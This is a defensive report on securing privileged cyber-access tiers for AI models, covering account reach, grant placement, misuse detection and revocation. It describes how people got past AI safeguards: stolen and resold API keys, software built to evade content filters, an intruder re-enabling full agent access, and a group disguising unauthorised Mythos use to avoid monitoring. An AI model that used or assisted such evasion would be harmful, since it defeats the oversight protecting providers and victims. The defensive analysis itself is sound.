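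OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that approval for the programme doesn't configure a customer's tools, environment or scope of work. It advises customers to compare each action an agent proposes with the approved scope before the agent carries it out, and to hold ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. It also advises them to limit file and network access with controls the agent cannot change, and to block actions whenever the review system is unavailable. OpenAI does not enforce this advice. For a responder reading evidence, the simplest way to apply these limits is to give the agent a read-only copy of the logs on a machine with no route to the hospital's live systems. Hostile text in the logs could still mislead the responder, but the agent couldn't act on it in those systems.

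## Working out what a compromised account can reach

Even with all these controls, an intruder will sometimes get into an approved account. The harm they can do then depends on what the account can use, read and change, and an organisation can work out most of this beforehand. Accounts within one team can differ greatly. For example, a responder's account may hold evidence from an open investigation, while an administrator's may hold no evidence but let an intruder give relaxed safeguards to anyone.

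### Listing an account's reach

An account's reach falls under four heads:

- model capabilities, counting only what the account gets beyond the public models, because an intruder can open an ordinary account of his own
- stored data, such as evidence, source code and notes on vulnerabilities that nobody has patched yet
- connected tools and agents, which can act on other systems
- administrative powers, such as adding users or switching on a grant

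A team can fill in the list for one account as follows:

1. Assume that the intruder already has a working session or key. How he got it doesn't matter here.
2. Under each head, write down what the account can do straight away.
3. Add anything the account can switch on, for itself or for another account, without a second person's approval.
4. Sign in with the account and check the list. Also try things that the user isn't supposed to reach.
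5. Cross out whatever the intruder could get just as easily without the account.

The table shows what an attacker could reach through each of three accounts at the hospital, assuming the hospital has only the lowest access tier. The entries describe a plausible setup, but another hospital's could be quite different.

| Head | Responder | Administrator | Automated log analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
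| Model capabilities beyond the public ones | Fewer refusals for malware analysis and incident response | Perhaps none at first, but the administrator can assign the grant | Same as the responder's, for whoever holds the key |
| Stored data | Past conversations, logs, malware samples, notes on unpatched flaws | Names of approved users, security settings | Logs the server can read, reports it writes |
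| Connected tools and agents | Code repositories and security tools linked to her agent | Usually few | Whatever the script can do with its results, such as opening a ticket |
| Administrative powers | None | Adding users, assigning the grant, linking cloud accounts | None, unless somebody gave its service account an administrator's role |

An intruder in the responder's account would probably gain most from her stored data. Daybreak Blue barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed advanced attack requests in OpenAI's own test, so an intruder who wants exploits gains little from the model at that tier. But if she has asked the model which of the hospital's servers share a flaw, the saved answer gives him a list of targets. He may also be the person she is investigating, and could learn from her conversations what she has found and missed.

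Zero data retention limits what the provider keeps, but it doesn't protect the case files on her laptop or a shared drive. It also has to be in place for the right account, because OpenAI sets it up for one exact API organisation and endpoint. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud infrastructure they control. An intruder who took over that cloud account might be able to read the data. A simple precaution is to move the evidence elsewhere when a case closes, so that a stolen account exposes one investigation rather than two years of them.

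Each tool the responder connects adds to what a compromised account can reach. OpenAI says the Daybreak plugin for Codex can scan code continuously, investigate findings across the customer's security tools and prepare patches for review. This helps a small team, but it also means one account can lead to the source code, alerts and patches. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI suggests starting with a single repository, branch or alert. In August it advised customers to run security work in environments without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet.

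OpenAI also urged Codex users to switch from full-access mode to auto-review, which evaluates actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out. This helps when the agent attempts something it shouldn't, but an intruder who controls the account may be able to switch back to full access unless the organisation has locked the setting.

What an intruder can reach through the automated workload depends on whether he has only the key or the whole server. A key copied from a code repository lets him send requests to the model, but doesn't give him access to the hospital's logs. If he controls the server, he can also use the program's permissions to read those logs.

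An API key also has the access granted to its project. Suppose a larger hospital has Daybreak Red and enables it on one API project so a tester can validate exploits. If the log-analysis script uses a key from the same project, anyone who steals that key can send requests to the Red models, even though the script doesn't need them. Using separate projects for the two jobs would prevent this with little extra work.

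The administrator's account may be the most dangerous of the three, because it can create new access. At Anthropic, administrators can add people to an approved workspace or role without a new application, up to the tier's limit. They can also link more cloud accounts to the same organisation. An intruder could use either power to give his own account the approved access, and that account might keep working after the real administrator changed her sign-in. The hospital therefore needs to know which users and linked accounts it had before the break-in.

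### Where the grant sits

The number of accounts worth stealing depends largely on where the provider attaches the access grant. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of 2 December 2026 and OpenAI's as of 30 November.

| Product | Where the grant sits | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan | The whole organisation | Every user |
| Claude Enterprise | A custom role | Members of the groups that have the role |
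| Claude Console | A workspace other than the default one | Members of the workspace; in the upper tiers, every organisation administrator also counts as a seat |
| Claude through a cloud provider | A linked cloud account or project | Presumably anyone, and any program, that the cloud account's own permissions allow to use Claude |
| ChatGPT and Codex | A role in the workspace | Users with the role, once they turn Daybreak on |
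| OpenAI API | A project other than the default one | Anyone, and any program, with a key from the project |

The Team plan is the most exposed, and the customer can't narrow its access. That access also turns on automatically, so a small organisation has to choose between getting access quickly and limiting exposure. Alternatives include Claude Enterprise and a separate Claude organisation for security staff only, which is possible because Anthropic treats each organisation as its own applicant.

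Neither company will attach a grant to the default workspace or project in its API. This is sensible because new scripts and hastily made keys tend to end up there.

In Claude Enterprise, an owner can assign the custom role that carries the grant without holding the grant themselves. Anthropic's built-in roles don't include it, so an owner's account has ordinary safeguards unless somebody also gives it the custom role. An intruder in the owner's account would need an extra step to reach the relaxed safeguards, and a colleague could notice the resulting change.

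OpenAI's customers set up workspace access and API access separately, and turning on one does not turn on the other. A team that works only in Codex can leave access off in its API projects, so none of its API keys will have it. OpenAI recommends keeping Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turning it on only for the role that needs it.

An organisation's exposure can grow without anyone receiving a new role. When OpenAI approves a workspace for Red, it also relaxes the safeguards on some newer models for users who have only Blue. Every Blue account in that workspace can then do more, though whoever applied for Red may not have considered those users. Something similar can happen with Anthropic's tiers, which also take in new models as they come out. An approved account then gains capabilities with each release, whether or not anybody reviews who has one.

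Leftover access also creates exposure. When a customer moves Daybreak from one project to another, the old project may still have access, and OpenAI asks the customer to say whether to remove it. A team that has just got the new project working can easily forget the old one, whose keys may still be in scripts that nobody maintains.

Cloud accounts are harder to generalise about, because the cloud provider's permissions determine who inside the account can call Claude. If the hospital links the account that also runs its public website, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the website could gain use of the grant. Anthropic advises organisations with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account and to treat it "like any other privileged access". This advice seems just as good for an organisation with one tier.

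### Switches that are off by default

OpenAI's approval has no effect until somebody turns Daybreak on. This extra step guards against accidents, but whether it stops an intruder depends on which setting is off and whose account the intruder has taken over.

A responder doing ordinary programming can leave the toggle in the Codex app off, so that the standard safeguards apply to any odd request from her or her agent. But an intruder who has signed in as her can turn the toggle on with one click. In OpenAI's Responses API, the same choice is a setting in the request, so anyone who has the key can change it.

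The role and project settings are stronger, because the responder can't change them. If an intruder has the billing clerk's account, and the clerk's role doesn't include Daybreak, the intruder can't turn it on. An intruder with the account of someone who owns a single API project can't turn it on either. But an intruder with the account of a workspace owner or API organisation owner can change these settings, and would have to wait only minutes.

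An administrator at an organisation with only Blue can't turn on Red, because no setting in the customer's account gives access that OpenAI has withheld. Not applying for a tier is therefore the only control here that still keeps it off if an attacker takes over an administrator's account. This is a good reason not to apply for Red just in case, particularly for a hospital whose staff never write exploits.

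An organisation could better protect its own access settings by requiring two administrators to approve any change to a grant. Neither company's setup instructions include this step, and it would make changes harder on a Friday night, when the organisation would need to reach two people instead of one. An easier measure is to alert several people whenever somebody changes the role or the project, using an inbox outside the organisation's own network.

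### An example with 100 staff

A company might have 100 staff, including 12 responders and 3 administrators. If the grant covers the whole organisation, an attacker who compromises any of the 100 accounts can use the grant. If the company limits the grant to a responder role, only 15 accounts give the attacker a way in: those of the 12 responders and those of the 3 administrators, who can assign the role even if they don't hold it themselves.

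Suppose that each account has a 1% chance of compromise in a year and that the accounts are independent of one another. For *n* exposed accounts,

chance of at least one compromise = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that at least one account is compromised in a year is about 63% with 100 accounts and about 14% with 15. The expected number of compromised accounts falls from 1 a year to 0.15.

The 1% rate is only an illustration. It is also unrealistic to assume that accounts are compromised independently, since one phishing campaign can catch several people and a flaw in the company's single sign-on can expose everybody at once. In the extreme case, where either all the accounts are compromised together or none are, the chance of a compromise is 1% whether the grant covers 100 accounts or 15. With 15, the intruder would get fewer accounts that have the grant, but he may only need one. Most companies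 face both isolated thefts and failures that all the accounts share, and narrowing the grant helps a great deal against the former but very little against the latter.

The accounts probably don't all have the same chance of being compromised either. Attackers have more reason to pursue responders and administrators than other staff. If those 15 accounts each had a 3% chance and the other 85 stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 73% across the whole organisation and 37% within the role. Hardware keys might instead make the 15 less likely to be compromised than the rest. The narrower grant is safer in either case, but how much safer depends on rates that few organisations know.

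The calculation is also a reason not to remove too many people. The company loses nothing by removing 85 people who never use the grant, but removing two of the 12 responders would lower the 14% only to about 12%, and could leave the company without an approved person on a weekend when it needs one.

An intruder in any of the three administrators' accounts could extend the grant to the other 85 staff, but the calculation treats all 15 accounts alike. Although the chance that at least one of those three is compromised is only about 3% at the assumed rate, money for extra protection should go to them first.

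### Stolen credentials for sale

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content through the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. It sued ten unnamed people that December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four of them and describes keys stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. These are allegations in a civil case.

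Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides its members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The providers often sold different levels of service at different prices. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. According to the complaint, three other users got in but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

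Microsoft's public announcement says the network scraped customers' exposed credentials from public sources. Its complaint, however, says that exactly how the defendants got all the keys is unknown. Exposed keys are a common problem, so scraping could easily explain many of the thefts, but a company that has removed keys from its public code still can't be sure its keys are safe.

Someone with no use for an API key can still steal it and sell access to people who wouldn't know how to steal one. One email to Microsoft's lawyers about the case claimed that a single proxy service had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed the number, and suspected members of the network were blaming one another at the time. Still, a defender working out what an API key can reach should allow for many strangers using it at once.

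Storm-2139 shows that a market exists for stolen AI access, but it involved images rather than cyberattacks, so it doesn't show what criminals would pay for relaxed cyber safeguards. Microsoft let only approved customers take full control of the Azure service's content filters, which is similar to an access tier. It is unclear from the complaint's account of the facts whether any of the stolen keys came from such a customer. The defendants allegedly built software to get round the filters. A key from an approved customer might have spared them part of that work, so it would probably have been worth more to them than an ordinary one.

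### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The closest known case to a compromise of restricted cyber access began with a supplier. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. At the time, only the companies in Project Glasswing were supposed to have it, for security work. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the next day that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

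One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group used this person's access and then guessed where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes the entry point as a system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors.

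The evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview seems good. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models, but this is less certain. The reports describe people sending prompts to a model, not copying it. The group had reportedly carried out no cyberattacks with Mythos Preview and still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared.

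Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. It had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic made that statement within about a day of Bloomberg's report and doesn't appear to have published the result of the investigation since.

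Checks on Glasswing's members could not have prevented this, because the group didn't go through any of them. A list of approved users would also have missed the contractor's account. An organisation should therefore include its suppliers' accounts when it works out what an intruder could reach. The method above also involves trying things that a user isn't supposed to reach. If the reports are right, the contractor's account could reach a model that was protected partly by outsiders not knowing where to look, and a written list of the account's intended uses would not have shown that.

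The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice who was using it. If this is true, fear of being caught by monitoring kept the group from asking one of the world's strongest cyber models about hacking, even after the access controls had failed. But only the group and perhaps Anthropic know what it asked the model, and the group has an interest in appearing harmless.

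### What a thief gains over an open-weight model

Critics of restricted access point out that attackers can already use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If such a model is nearly as good as the restricted ones, stealing an approved account gives an attacker little extra capability.

The best public measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

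In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks on skills such as finding flaws and analysing compiled programs, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's responders used, came out in June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at all four levels of difficulty.

The other kind was a long simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

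An attacker who wants a model to run a whole intrusion may therefore gain more from a stolen account than one who only needs answers to a few specific questions. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. A lag in months is a coarse measure, since it depends on when companies happened to release the models AISI used for comparison.

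If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models in early December 2026 would match closed models released between about May and August, so they would have passed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which date from April. But AISI says its result doesn't predict this, because those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. Open-weight models kept up with the slower progress before April, but they may or may not keep up with the jump.

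On these figures, the value of the model behind a stolen account depends heavily on the tier. A thief with a Daybreak Blue account gets newer general-purpose models than he could download, but they refuse almost all advanced attack requests. For writing exploits, a free open-weight model several months behind might well be more useful, because it will often answer such requests. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but answered after a few repeat attempts.

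A stolen Red account is worth much more, because the specialised models behind it refuse far less. If a lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between about March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation, because AISI compared open-weight models with general-purpose and coding models, not specialised ones. Even four months is a long time for an attacker to have a tool that finds flaws in bulk if the software's owners haven't had time to patch them.

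Stealing an account saves a criminal little money on a single attack. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Few criminals would steal an account just to avoid costs that low. The saving could be large for someone searching through a whole operating system. OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel reportedly cost $1.2 million, and a thief doing the same work would charge it to the victim until the account reached a billing limit.

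A stolen account also has disadvantages for the attacker, because the provider can watch the traffic and end the session, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 spies. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once an attacker has downloaded it. A careful attacker may therefore prefer an open-weight model that is several months behind to a stolen account that could expose him, but one who is in a hurry or lacks the servers to run a large model may still choose the account.

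So the critics are largely right about model capabilities at the lowest tiers and probably wrong about them at the highest. Their argument doesn't cover the other three categories, because an open-weight model wouldn't give a thief the hospital's logs, its list of unpatched servers or the right to add users to its workspace. For a hospital with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, these are probably most of what a thief would gain, and the hospital can reduce them without either company's permission.

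## Detecting misuse and withdrawing access

Even if an organisation limits what a stolen account can reach, somebody still has to notice the theft. This is harder with approved accounts than with ordinary ones, because once a provider relaxes its safeguards for a user, the content of her requests becomes poor evidence of misuse. A request for a working exploit from a bakery's account probably means something is wrong, but the same request from a penetration tester's account is probably part of her job.

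Harmless requests don't prove that an account is being used honestly. The people who reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission built websites with it, which a filter looking for attacks would not have flagged. Comparing an account's activity with its past activity, or with facts outside the conversation, is more useful.

### Signals of misuse

| Signal | Innocent explanation | What the provider can see | What only the customer knows |
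|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from a new place or device | Travel, a replacement laptop | Network address and some device details, if users sign in directly | Where the user is and which devices she has |
| Target outside the agreed scope | The client has extended the job | Names and addresses in prompts and in an agent's actions | What the client agreed to |
| Unusual volume or hours | An incident or a deadline | Number and time of requests | Shift rosters and open cases |
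| Newly added users or linked accounts | New staff, outside help | The change and the account that made it | Whether a manager asked for it |
| Attack traffic from the user's own machine | An authorised test | Usually nothing, once she has copied the answer elsewhere | Activity on its own network and devices |

Neither company's published rules require customers to list the targets for each job, so usually only the customer can tell that a request falls outside the job's scope. A provider might still notice an obvious case, such as someone using a hospital's account to ask about a bank's login page.

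Customers need logs to help detect misuse. Anthropic's Compliance API gives them a record of logins, administrators' actions and new API keys. It also covers the content of Claude Code sessions, a feature still in beta, but not prompts and responses on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. OpenAI offers enterprise customers logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use.

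This leaves a gap when a thief copies an API key and uses it from his own machine. The hospital may record everything its own scripts send, but the thief's requests never pass through its network. Only the provider receives them, and under zero data retention it doesn't keep them.

If compromises are rare, most alerts will be false. Let *p* be the share of approved organisations with a compromised account, *d* the share of those that monitoring flags, and *a* the share of the others that it flags by mistake. Then

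share of alerts that are real = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of 2,000 approved organisations have an account compromised in a year, and that monitoring flags 90% of those organisations and 5% of the rest. The provider gets 18 real alerts and 99 false ones, so about 15% are real. If it acts only when two independent signals with these error rates agree, it gets about 16 real alerts and 5 false ones, and the share of real alerts rises to about 77%.

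During an incident, though, the signals are not independent. A responder on a Saturday night signs in from a clean laptop over her phone's connection, pastes in thousands of lines of attack commands and asks an administrator to add two people from an outside firm. Her response to the incident sets off most of the alarms in the table at once. If she uses the account only in emergencies, there is also little past behaviour to compare with, although regular drills would provide some. The customer could also warn the provider about the incident through a channel the intruder doesn't control.

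### What the provider keeps

Some misuse appears only when software examines many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A system that examines each request separately and then discards it would miss the repetition. It would also miss a spying campaign that an attacker splits into small, plausible tasks.

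But keeping a responder's prompts for a month creates another copy of the evidence in them for somebody to steal or demand in court.

Anthropic prioritizes monitoring, and since June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for at least 30 days. Everyone enrolled in its Cyber Verification Program must accept retention. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

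As of 2 December, an organisation with a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models could use the cyber programme with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply under a temporary exemption for Fable, and that the company may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. Even so, a red team with such an exemption would have relaxed classifiers and no stored history that could be checked for patterns of misuse, which would make its account especially useful to a thief. An exemption seems easier to justify for Defense Access, where the need for confidentiality is just as great and the model does less for an attacker.

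OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak. By default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Eligible Daybreak customers can arrange zero data retention, but an API project that has it needs Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for particular models, according to its data rules of 23 November. Under Private Retention, it stores the content encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. In both cases it notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but would also warn anyone misusing the models.

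### Monitoring without reading

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented Private Safety Processing in August as a challenge to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. The designs are similar but differ in who receives the alert.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
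|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | In the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this | On the customer's infrastructure under zero data retention; otherwise with OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys |
| What automated systems examine | A rolling window of traffic | Patterns across related interactions |
| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
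| Who reviews the content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share it with OpenAI |
| Availability | Not yet general on 2 December | A listed option for API customers by 23 November |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the system looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It should therefore be able to catch an attacker who tries hundreds of variations, and perhaps a key that is suddenly used in ways unusual for its owner. Anthropic says the system doesn't require review by Anthropic employees. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review.

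The customer then has to respond to the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank has staff to do this around the clock, but a hospital may have nobody available on a Saturday night. The arrangement could also fail if the person reading the alerts is misusing the account, or if an intruder controls the inbox. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the company would suspend an account if a customer ignored a serious alert.

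Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act, so a dishonest customer can't just ignore the alert. But a red team doing its job and a criminal may trigger alerts with the same category and severity, so OpenAI would have to ask the customer or risk suspending the wrong people. The customer can investigate with its own records and appeal.

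It is also unclear how well either system links activity across customers. Anthropic wants to detect misuse spread over several accounts, which is presumably harder when each customer's data is stored in that customer's own cloud. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

### Defenders who carry out attacks

Someone who steals an account should at least behave differently from its owner. A dishonest owner is harder to spot, and some security professionals do commit attacks. Two Americans in the field, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, pleaded guilty in December 2025, and the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports that each received four years in prison. With a third man, Angelo Martino, they used the BlackCat ransomware against several American victims in 2023. They agreed to give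 its administrators 20% of any ransom, and one victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin.

Martino, who was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026, had also betrayed clients he was supposed to help as a ransomware negotiator. BlackCat's operators paid him for the confidential negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The information helped the attackers get the largest ransoms they could.

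All three men had real jobs in the industry, and two of them, Martin and Martino, worked at the same firm. Martin joined it after the conspiracy had begun, so even a background check would probably have found nothing.

The case is weaker evidence about AI access. Neither of the department's accounts mentions AI, and the men rented their ransomware, so they may have had little use for a model. Safeguards on a model would not have stopped Martino from passing on what he knew about his clients. Three convictions also don't show how common such people are. But the case does show that a verified defender can't be assumed to be safe.

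Controls against insiders have to concern what people do after approval:

- A reviewer can match sessions to work. If each session carries a case number, a ransomware sample that belongs to no open case stands out.
- A second person can approve the riskiest requests. That person should come from another team, because Martino and Martin were colleagues and could have approved each other's work.
- Somebody who doesn't use the grant should receive the alerts and hold the logs, so that a suspect can't dismiss or delete them.
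- The client can sign the scope of each test.

Hardware keys, certifications and references do almost nothing to stop misuse by an insider, who obtained them legitimately. Identity proofing doesn't prevent this misuse either, but it lets the provider ban the person instead of just the account.

### Withdrawing access

Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's Daybreak help pages set out a full procedure for a compromised account. The order below is a judgement based on how the two companies' products work.

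1. **Suspend the grant.** This restores the standard safeguards whichever session or key the intruder holds. In OpenAI's API, an organisation owner can turn Daybreak off for the project, which takes up to 15 minutes. If the intruder may control an administrator's account, the provider should do it, since he could turn the grant back on.
2. **End every session.** Replacing a lost key may not sign out a thief who is already in. The user should also remove any sign-in method she doesn't recognise.
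3. **Revoke keys and tokens.** This includes the federation rules that issue new tokens, because an Anthropic access token can last up to 24 hours. The customer should also remove users and linked cloud accounts that the intruder may have added. Anthropic automatically deactivates API keys that it finds exposed, but a privately stolen key needs somebody to report it.
4. **Preserve the logs.** Both companies normally delete content after about 30 days. If an intruder has been active for 45 days, the record of the first 15 may already be gone, and another day disappears with each day of delay. The customer should ask the provider to hold what remains, copy its own logs somewhere the intruder can't reach, and disable projects instead of deleting them.
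5. **Find out what the intruder requested and received.** An exploit for an unpatched flaw matters more than a summary of a public report. The investigators should also check which old conversations and files he could open. If nobody kept the content, the safest assumption is that he read everything in the account's reach.
6. **Tell the customer and anyone else affected.** The provider should call a number it had before the incident instead of sending an email. Owners of systems he targeted need to know, as do the maintainers of software in which he found a flaw.
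7. **Verify again before restoring access.** The user repeats the identity check and registers new keys on a clean device, and the organisation confirms in writing who should have the grant. It makes sense to restore the lowest useful tier first.

The order should change if an agent is attacking someone's live system, because the owner needs a call immediately, even if nobody yet knows how the agent got there. If the suspect is an insider, the first four steps should happen before that person learns of the investigation.

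Starting account recovery at OpenAI doesn't by itself remove Daybreak access, so a thief with an open session might be able to use that access during the 48-hour wait. A member whose keys have been stolen should therefore both report the theft and start recovery.

### Suspending the wrong person

Suppose the provider's monitoring flags the hospital's responder at 02:00 on Sunday, while she is working out how the ransomware spreads. If the provider closes her account, she loses the model, her earlier conversations and perhaps the timeline she was building. A two-day review would outlast the most urgent part of her work.

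Falling back to standard access does less damage. OpenAI says losing trusted access doesn't delete a user's account or existing chats. She could probably still get help with her notes and simple log questions, but would need a local model or an outside firm to analyse the captured malware.

A simple calculation shows why the fallback matters. Let *C* be the cost of suspending an honest user and *H* the harm of leaving an attacker active. Suspension is worthwhile if

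chance that the user is an attacker > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

A provider can act on weaker evidence when its response is milder. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly locking out a defender does 10 units of harm and leaving an attacker active does 20. The provider should then lock the account once the chance that an attacker is using it passes 33%. If a milder fallback reduces the harm to the defender to 3 units and stops the attacker equally well, the provider can act at 13%.

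The fallback works against an attacker who wants the relaxed model, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading the responder's old conversations. The response should therefore depend on the kind of alert. Unusual requests from a familiar device justify a fallback and a phone call, while a session that appears in two countries at once justifies ending it in both. For exploit development, where *H* is much larger, the provider should suspend access first and call afterwards.

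An intruder with an administrator's account in Claude Console might deliberately trigger a suspension by adding users until the organisation exceeds its seat limit in one of the upper tiers. This would cut off the whole team, which is another reason to alert several people whenever the list of users changes.

### Figures the companies publish

Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's Daybreak help pages give no figures for suspensions, false alarms or compromised approved accounts. They also have no information on how many suspended users get their access back, or how quickly.

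Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still produce false positives for approved users, but doesn't say how many. In its September announcement, it also wrote that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from enterprise customers. It didn't give a number or say whether any of those customers were in the cyber programme. OpenAI didn't say how many people lost Daybreak Blue because of its verification fault.

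OpenAI's count of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September could be used to calculate rates of compromise and mistaken withdrawal of access, but there are no public figures for how often either happens. An outsider can't tell whether compromises are rare or the companies seldom detect them, and a hospital can't estimate how likely it is to lose access by mistake.

Each company could publish four numbers for each tier every quarter: suspensions, suspensions it later reversed, the median time to restore access, and confirmed compromises. Publishing these would give attackers little help. The top tiers may have so few members that a count would identify one of them, but the companies could report those tiers together. The share of suspensions reversed would be the most useful number to responders, though a low share could also mean that few people appeal.
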